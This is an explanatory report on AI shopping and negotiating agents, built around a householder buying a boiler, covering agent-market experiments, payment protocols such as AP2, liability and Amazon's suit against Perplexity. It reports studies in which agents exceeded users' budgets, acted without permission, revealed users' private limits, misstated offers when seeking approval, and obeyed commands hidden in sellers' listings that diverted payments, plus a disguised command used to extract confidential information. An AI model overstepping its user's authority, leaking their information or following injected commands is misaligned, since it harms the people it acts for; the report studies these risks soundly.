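In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then handed over the actual goods.

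Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told people only afterwards which one was real. In the real version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance that their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

For the same item, an agent running on Opus earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trades. The estimates may be slightly too high because Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

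| Result | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of the same broken folding bike | $65 | $38 |
| Sale price of the same lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
| Average fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| People who preferred this model's results, out of 28 | 17 | 11 |

People hardly noticed the difference. Their fairness ratings were almost identical for the two models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results, which could easily be chance (p = 0.345). With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the test could have missed a mild preference for Opus's results.

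Perhaps a few dollars didn't matter much to someone who was pleased to get a bike. But these people had a better chance of noticing than most shoppers, because Anthropic showed them the results from all four markets. The householder will see only what her own agent achieved. If it pays $5,700 for a boiler that a better agent would have got for $5,400, she will probably never find out, and so will have no reason to change agents.

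She also can't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the tactics made no significant difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic test how well the agents understood their owners' tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their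 owners. The householder's agent would have the same problem if she forgot to tell it that she might sell the house in two years.

According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better in this experiment. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. Colleagues swapping books may not mind this. But if the householder's agent accepted a later installation date so that another family could have heat sooner, it would be giving away something that belonged to her.

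### The advantage of answering first

A shopping agent also has to find the right sellers, which is harder in a large market. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that offered certain items and features at the lowest price, and a purchase was worth something to the customer only if it met every requirement. The customers' agents had to ask the businesses' agents for details such as prices. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

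When the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches and look through pages of results. The commercial models still did better than simple rules such as choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. An agent therefore won't necessarily search more widely than the householder would.

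The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold, though GPT-4.1 showed a smaller bias in one test, choosing the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third. The researchers conclude that businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell. However, the ratio doesn't measure how much quality an agent would give up for a faster reply.

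This bias could make the householder miss out on the $600 repair. The boiler marketplace's agent would reply within seconds, while a heating engineer might not see her message until the evening. By then, her agent could have bought a boiler. She could prevent this by having the payment system refuse any purchase before Thursday, which would give everyone time to answer.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated, using invented credentials, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or commands hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. But with GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the business that used them.

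All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more patient and harder to fool. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents should assist people rather than replace them, particularly in high-stakes purchases. That can still suit the householder, who has several days to judge one purchase, even though people in the trading game lost the benefit of good advice by interfering with it. Those players had less than a minute to judge each swap.

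### Budgets and opening prices

Once an agent has found a seller, it may have to haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale price, which it was not supposed to go below. They could negotiate for up to 30 rounds.

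Agents sometimes went over their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven models in 0.4% to 4.8%. This never happened when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the risk fell on users with the smallest budgets. This is another reason to have the payment system enforce the householder's spending limit.

When buyers could spend 20% more than the retail price, several models paid more than retail, often after the seller had asked for the budget and the buyer had revealed it. Discounts also shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest. Part of this gap probably exists because an agent with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But agents with more money also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was below their limit.

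The householder might therefore tell her agent that she can spend $5,500 rather than $7,000, and ask it to report any more expensive offers without accepting them. She would lose some of the benefit of confiding in it, because an agent that thought $5,500 was all she had might not look for a $6,000 boiler that would save her more than the extra $500 in gas bills.

Some agents had the opposite problem and bargained for too long. Weaker agents buying on small budgets sometimes kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. For someone without heat, losing a day this way could matter more than the discount.

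The opening price matters too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which three older Gemini models bargained for a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller started at $550, and $432 when the seller started at $520. When the buyer's agent named a price first, the average fell to $423. Going first also helped Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more that way. If the householder's agent has a competitor's quote, she could reasonably tell it to open with a low figure based on that quote.

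### Agreements that break the user's instructions

An agent can reach an agreement, even at a good price, while breaking its user's instructions. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests for this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and private sales. Each agent has a limit it must not cross, a range of offers for which it must ask permission, and information it must keep private. A fixed program sets the other side's offers, so every agent faces the same opponent. In 30% of the scenarios the user tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

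Liu tested 17 open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026, counting a breach whenever an agent went beyond the user's limit, acted without permission or revealed something private. Depending on the model, agents got the right outcome without a breach in 6% to 75% of negotiations. A simple program that followed hand-written rules did so in 92%, although its rules drew on knowledge of how the test had been built. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach, and the share for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%.

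The user couldn't discover many of these breaches from the final price, because in 29% of the agreements that involved a breach, the terms were still better than her limit. Some agents also asked her to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. One model did this in 27% of negotiations, and the others in 7% or fewer. After the user tightened her limit, 13% of the agreements met only the old one.

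Liu also measured how much users lose when their limit is revealed, which the models did in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The rule-following program normally captured 70% of the gain available to its user. When Liu added one sentence stating the user's limit, that gain fell to zero, because the other side offered exactly the limit and wouldn't move. If the householder's agent revealed her $7,000 ceiling to such an opponent, she would pay $7,000 for a boiler she could have had for $5,400. This is close to the worst case, since Liu notes that today's AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

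Pressure from invented deadlines and made-up company policies hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. Aggressive opening offers lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, stonewalling by 9, and commands hidden in the other side's messages by 12. The result for deadlines suggests an advantage of sending an agent. Maker A's discount that expires at midnight might rush the householder into a decision without having the same effect on her agent.

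Liu didn't test the leading commercial models, and switched off or limited reasoning in several of the models tested, so the best agents available may do considerably better. Each agent also faced only one counterparty, so the results don't show whether newer models still accept the first offer they receive.

### Unequal agents

A large boiler maker can afford the best agent because it spreads the cost over thousands of sales. If better agents win better terms, the householder starts at a disadvantage.

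Estimates of how much a weaker agent would cost her vary widely. In the experiments by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, weak buyers' agents facing a strong seller's agent paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer's agent did, which would be roughly $60 to $110 on a $5,400 boiler. In Project Deal, the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers was about 12% of the average price, which would be about $660 on the same boiler. Neither percentage applies directly to a boiler. Project Deal involved second-hand belongings, which have no standard price and so leave more room for haggling. The sales in the other experiments averaged $1.4 million, so they must have consisted largely of property. A new boiler with a published price is probably closer to the lower estimate.

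Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When the seller's agent ran on GPT-3.5, the choice of buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. When the buyer's agent ran on GPT-3.5, the choice of seller's model changed it by 14.9 points. If this pattern held for boilers, paying for a better agent would save the householder little, and she would do better to look for a maker whose agent was weak. In Project Deal, however, a better model helped buyers and sellers by about the same amount.

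Some people will reasonably choose a weaker agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. But users can choose sensibly only if they know how good the agent is, and the people in Project Deal couldn't tell from their results. Users would need published tests in which different agents bargain for the same goods.

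Another approach is to make bargaining skill matter less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. The householder's agent could publish one specification and invite sealed bids by Thursday. Each bidder would name a price only once, so negotiating skill would help it little. The result would depend on how the householder worded the request. If she invited bids for a new boiler, only companies that sell boilers would reply. If she asked for reliable heat through the winter, the engineer could also bid $600 for the repair.

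Providers might also agree on how their agents should treat one another. According to Ifeng's summary, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching fair outcomes, and is working on norms for negotiations between models. The company is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. Some suspicion is clearly necessary. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found new tactics that weaken the other agent's ability to represent its user. One agent used a disguised command to try to extract confidential information from its opponent.

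A norm of fairness would protect people with weak agents, but it would also limit what a strong agent could win for its user. If one provider runs the agents on both sides, it would in effect decide, by setting their norms, how two of its own customers divide the gain.

### Sending an agent to buy the boiler

The householder's best reason to send an agent may be to save time. Suppose she could get boiler B for $5,400 by spending six hours on quotes and haggling, while her agent could get it for $5,500 with 20 minutes of her attention. She would pay $100 to save five hours and 40 minutes, or about $18 an hour. Many people would accept that, especially if they had no heating. But if the agent also bought a $400 service plan because it had no information that she might move, she would pay about $88 for each hour saved.

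An agent might also find offers she would miss. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses don't list every option on their websites. People have to phone to find out about the rest, while agents can ask with almost no effort. Her agent could ask both makers about ex-display boilers, cancelled installation slots and a discount for removing the old boiler herself.

In exchange, she gives up control over what the vendors learn about her and over small decisions that turn out to matter. When she talks to maker B's agent herself, she can notice that it has become vague about noise and ask again. Her own agent might report only that boiler B meets the requirements.

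She could make the decisions that are hardest to undo herself. The agent could collect quotes until Thursday and bargain within a limit lower than her real one, but only she could accept an offer. That would make the agent more like the adviser in the trading game, where people tended to reject good proposals that looked unfamiliar. To avoid that mistake, she could decide how much a quieter boiler or a longer warranty is worth to her before she sees any offers.

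If she gets maker B's price herself before the agent starts, she can use it to judge the agent's bargaining as well as its shortlist. If the agent comes back with a higher price for the same boiler on the same terms, she will know it did worse than she did in one conversation. If the price is lower, she still won't know whether a stronger agent would have done better.

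## Who answers for a purchase, and what commerce protocols record

Suppose the householder wants boiler B, which her agent has found for $5,400. The agent has to place the order and pay, and maker B has to decide whether the agent really acts for her. Technology companies and card networks have written protocols, or shared technical rules, for this stage. These protocols provide good evidence of what she authorised, but very little about whether her agent served her well.

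### From the first message to the payment

No single protocol covers the whole purchase. The main ones do different jobs, though some overlap.

| Protocol | Backers | What it does | In the boiler purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | Carries messages between agents from different companies | Her agent asks maker B's agent for a quote |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | Gives agents a common way to search a shop, fill a cart and check out | Her agent adds the boiler and its installation to a cart |
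| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets an assistant place an order with a shop and pay with a restricted token | She orders the boiler without leaving ChatGPT |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Records what the user authorised an agent to buy and pay | She signs for boiler B at $5,400 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol; Agent Pay | Visa; Mastercard | Help shops and banks recognise approved agents | Maker B's website can tell her agent from an unknown bot |

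A2A carries messages on any subject, while UCP and ACP deal with the sale. Both sales protocols depend on the information shops supply. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* points out that Instant Checkout, OpenAI's service for buying inside ChatGPT, lacked information on whether items were in stock. That would be a serious gap for someone who needs a boiler this week.

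AP2 adds security to a purchase that runs on another commerce protocol. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves catalogues and carts to that protocol and is compatible with UCP. AP2's signed documents can also be sent inside ordinary A2A messages, according to the online guide *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*.

The details of AP2 may change, because Google has handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), an unofficial site, reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group working on payments, and that the group is also drawing on Mastercard's system for recording what a user intended.

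### Buying the boiler with the user present

AP2's central document is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. A digital signature shows which key signed a document and whether anyone has altered the text since.

The protocol divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent is the householder's personal agent, the merchant is maker B, and the credential provider is whoever holds her card details, such as her bank. The fourth role is maker B's payment processor, and the fifth is the "trusted surface", a screen that shows her the terms and takes her consent. This screen must run on ordinary code without a language model, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker.

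With the householder present, the purchase would run roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*.

1. Her agent assembles a cart with maker B, containing boiler B and installation in six days for $5,400.
2. Maker B signs a statement of the cart and its price, called the checkout.
3. Her agent chooses one of the cards that her bank holds for her.
4. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, for what she is buying, and a Payment Mandate, for what she is paying. The trusted surface shows her both and asks her to confirm, perhaps with a fingerprint.
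5. The trusted surface signs the mandates with her key. A hash of maker B's checkout links them. This is a short code calculated from the text, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to her bank, which checks it and issues a payment token. The bank may involve the card network at this point.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to maker B, which checks that the cart is still the same and starts the payment.
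8. Maker B's processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, then signs a receipt for the payment. Maker B signs a receipt for the order.

Maker B sees the whole cart. The card network sees the payment and the hash, but can't read the cart from it. Someone could still try to guess the contents by hashing thousands of likely purchases and looking for a match. AP2 therefore requires maker B to use a signature that comes out differently each time.

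Step 5 has a weakness, because AP2 allows the company that provides her agent to sign with its own key instead of hers. The record then proves only that the provider vouched for her consent. That may satisfy maker B, but if she and the provider dispute what she agreed to, the provider's evidence will be its own signature.

### Buying the boiler while she is away

If she doesn't want to approve the final purchase, she signs two "open" mandates in advance that set limits instead of specifying a finished cart. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* gives allowed merchants and acceptable items as examples. On Monday she might authorise a boiler of a certain size from maker A or maker B, for up to $5,500. The mandates name her agent's key so that no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

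She then leaves. On Thursday her agent assembles a cart, maker B signs the checkout, and the agent signs the final mandates with its own key. It sends each final mandate with the open mandate it is based on. Maker B must check the cart against her limits on what to buy, and her bank must check the payment against her limits on what to pay. If a check fails, they must refuse.

The checks must run in ordinary code. Even if Maker B's agent persuaded hers to buy a $6,200 boiler, the bank would still reject the payment. Once her agent has presented one pair of mandates, it can't present another unless it receives a rejection, which should stop it from buying two boilers on one authorisation.

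AP2 requires the agent to show each party only the limits it needs to check the purchase. Maker B's processor also checks the payment mandates, so it may see the buyer's $5,500 ceiling, but only after maker B has signed a price. A seller that kept the figure could still use it the next time she bought something.

Code can check only what someone has defined precisely, so anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 must supply a method for evaluating it. Code can easily check "at most $5,500" and could check "under 45 decibels" if the checkout gave a noise figure, but it couldn't check "quiet enough for the baby to sleep." When maker B or the bank can't determine whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the final terms herself.

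### Which record decides a dispute

The two mandates and two receipts are the evidence in a dispute. Whoever judges it first recalculates the hashes to confirm that all four documents belong to the same purchase. Which document matters most depends on what went wrong.

If maker B delivers a smaller boiler than the one in the cart, the checkout it signed is the best evidence against it. But if her agent put the smaller boiler in the cart and she approved it without noticing, the same documents support maker B's case, because they show that she signed an order for the boiler she received.

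If she was away, the open mandates matter more. A cart from a seller she hadn't allowed, or a payment of $6,200, would show that somebody failed to make a required check. But her limits would protect her only partly, because maker B checks the cart and also gains from the sale. A dishonest seller might approve a cart that broke her limits, although she could later prove it with the signed mandate.

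If a cart met every limit but was still a bad choice, she would have little evidence against the seller or the bank. Both would have done what the protocol required, so any complaint would be against her agent's provider.

AP2 supplies evidence about a purchase but doesn't specify how to resolve disputes, how long to keep the records or how to retrieve them. Her bank would normally hold the Payment Mandate but not the Checkout Mandate, which only her agent and maker B are expected to have. According to the specification, an automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate would be very useful. For now, the bank may have to request it from her agent and maker B, the two parties with the most to lose, so she should save her own copies on the day she buys.

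The protocol also doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. If her agent hired a specialist to arrange the loan, she would need some other record of who had told the specialist to do what.

### What the records leave out

In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues found that existing protocols create no obligation of loyalty to the user. They examined A2A, the Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools) and IBM's ACP, which is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's protocol of the same initials. These protocols help software connect but don't govern what happens afterward. The researchers warn that this lack of rules becomes a form of governance by default, since companies tend to do whatever the standards permit.

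The brief doesn't discuss AP2, which handles consent better. AP2's rules specify who must verify what, but none of them requires the shopping agent to serve its user's interests. The specification also doesn't cover how the agent decides what the user wants.

Two agents might each buy boiler B for $5,400. The first compares twelve boilers, looks into a repair and chooses boiler B because it suits the house. The second contacts only maker B, which pays the agent's provider an 8% commission, or $432. Both purchases could produce the same mandates and receipts. Nothing in the records would show whose interest the agent served, which offers it passed over or what commission the provider received.

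A commerce protocol could fix some of this by requiring sellers to state any commission they pay on the sale, since AP2 doesn't specify what a checkout contains. Maker B would then have to sign a false statement to hide the $432. But it could still pay the provider a yearly "marketing fee" that didn't appear in any checkout, so an auditor would also need to see the companies' accounts.

An agent could also ask several sellers for a signed checkout and keep the ones it rejected. If it paid $5,400 while holding a signed offer of $5,100 for the same boiler and installation, the choice would need explaining. But these offers would come only from sellers the agent had approached, so they would not show that a heating engineer it never contacted could have repaired the old boiler for $600.

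Another gap is that shops often can't tell an agent from its user, because the agent logs in with details the user has given it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want any shop, bank or hospital to be able to check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent is authorized to do. Senator Warner's bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, develop standards for this. According to the brief, nothing in the bill would require providers to adopt them.

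### Who bears the loss

The table shows who would probably end up paying under American law as it stands, assuming that her agent's provider uses standard consumer terms.

| Arrangement | Wrong item | Overpayment | Hidden commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | Maker B, if it sent something she hadn't ordered; the householder, if her agent ordered badly | The householder, unless the price broke a limit the bank should have enforced | The householder, unless the provider undertook to be loyal |
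| Direct dealing | Maker B, if its agent misdescribed the boiler; the householder, if she chose badly | The householder | Usually the householder |
| Neutral intermediary | The go-between, if the mistake was its own | The householder, unless the go-between treated her unfairly | The go-between, unless she gave informed consent |

An order placed by software can bind the person using the software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. If a user's agent orders a boiler within its authority, the user has probably bought it.

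**A wrong item.** If a seller's agent misleads her, her claim is clearest when she dealt with that agent directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but maker B would have trouble denying responsibility for what its sales agent told her.

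The Uniform Act also protects someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's software, such as ordering 11 radiators instead of one. If the software gave her no chance to correct the error, she can undo it, provided she acts promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods. The Act refers to errors made by the individual, and it is unclear whether that includes errors made by her agent, so she might lose this protection by using one.

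She would then turn to her agent's provider, whose terms probably cap what it owes her. If the cap were one year's fees, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, while replacing a boiler that was too small could easily cost $1,500. If she had used a neutral intermediary, she would probably have to claim against it, as with any dual agent.

**An overpayment.** People who agree to a poor price rarely have a legal remedy. If her agent paid $5,500 for boiler B when she could have had it for $5,400, the purchase was still within her limit, and nothing in the mandates suggests a mistake. Even if she found out, she would be unlikely to sue over $100.

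A payment above her limit is different because it may count as unauthorised use, for which the Truth in Lending Act caps a credit-card holder's liability at $50. But a charge doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A bank might argue that an agent holding her card details appeared to have authority to spend $6,200. AP2 would weaken that argument, because the bank would have received the $5,500 limit before approving the payment. No court seems to have tested this yet.

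A purchase can go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe failures that arise between agents and are beyond the control of any single organisation. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems whose members share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A purchase under AP2 is closest to the second kind. The members have agreed who checks a signature, but not who pays if two agents, each working as its owner intended, settle on a price that is much too high.

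**A hidden commission.** As with the car dealers, what the intermediary owes depends on whether it promised loyalty. A personal agent's provider or a neutral go-between would owe her the $432 if it had made that promise, but maker B's own sales agent never did and so would not owe her the money.

Without a promise of loyalty, she depends mainly on regulators. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines require people who endorse a product to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory cover agents, but don't know how the FTC will enforce them. The AI cases they cite concern false marketing, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims about its "AI lawyer", rather than agents with conflicts of interest.

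They also propose requiring companies to report incidents to the FTC when an agent causes financial damage or departs seriously from its instructions. This would work better for accidents than for favouritism, since a provider that takes secret commissions is unlikely to report itself.

### Which shops admit outside agents

A personal agent can do this work only where the seller will deal with it. American retailers have very different rules. PYMNTS reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, a fashion group, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

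Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, requires agents that buy for people to include a human review step and directs developers to integrate Shopify's checkout, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). eBay has banned outside shopping agents, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* (2026). RetailWire reports that Amazon has blocked dozens of them, including ChatGPT.

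These rules partly decide whether the householder uses one agent or many. If the boiler marketplace worked like QVC, she could sign open mandates and let her agent buy the boiler while she was at work. Under Shopify's policy, her agent could prepare the order, but she would have to review it before it went through. At a shop like Walmart, her agent could find the boiler, but she would then have to deal with the seller's agent. At one like Amazon, she would have to deal directly with the seller from the start. A neutral intermediary would need even more cooperation, because the seller would have to share confidential information with it as well as let it in.

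Without Amazon, any agent's search is far from complete. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's own website.

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes data from their accounts. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products without regard to their shopping history. A spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

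Meta had already answered part of this when it launched Muse, saying the agent can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. Perplexity, whose shopping agent is part of its Comet browser, accuses Amazon of wanting to keep showing people adverts and upsells. Its spokesperson compared Amazon to a store that lets customers bring a personal shopper only if the shopper works for the store, according to techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*, a repost of an article from *The Verge*.

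A shop has good reason to want to know when software logs in to its customers' accounts, and some agents will handle passwords insecurely. But Modern Retail put Amazon's advertising business at $56 billion, and much of that depends on people looking at its pages. A personal agent that ignored the adverts would threaten that income even if it were perfectly secure. If security were Amazon's only concern, it could admit agents that identified themselves and passed a test. The card networks' schemes could help, since they let a shop recognise an agent, but they don't oblige the shop to admit it.

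### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet did neither, and that it entered customers' accounts while looking like an ordinary human visitor, which also made it hard to block.

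In March 2026 a judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a ban pending trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case. In August the court overturned the ban.

The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. When someone asks Comet's assistant to shop on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or company,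 so the assistant couldn't be breaking it either.

The judges also worried that, on Amazon's reading of the hacking law, which is mainly a criminal statute, shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity to break in. Courts interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping this way.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't impress the court. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. The court found this harm abstract and wasn't sure that shoppers who had chosen to use the assistant would blame Amazon for it. Of the security risks Amazon's expert described, only one involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's.

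In September the appeals court let its earlier decision stand, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter because the court had left open whether Perplexity might be liable if new facts showed that it controlled the assistant closely enough to be accessing Amazon's servers itself.

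Perplexity's victory was narrow. The court said that its ruling wouldn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service, and it didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm its assistant caused. It also didn't order Amazon to admit any agents. Senator Warner's bill would create a duty to admit agents, but it hasn't become law.

The ruling may also cause problems for users. The court sided with Perplexity because it treated the shopper, who had also accepted Amazon's terms, as the one using the site. Amazon's message to people using Muse said that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is more likely to block an agent than to sue a customer over a boiler. But if the householder sent an agent to a marketplace with similar terms, she could be the one in breach of contract, even though the provider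 was the one that designed the agent to look like a human visitor.
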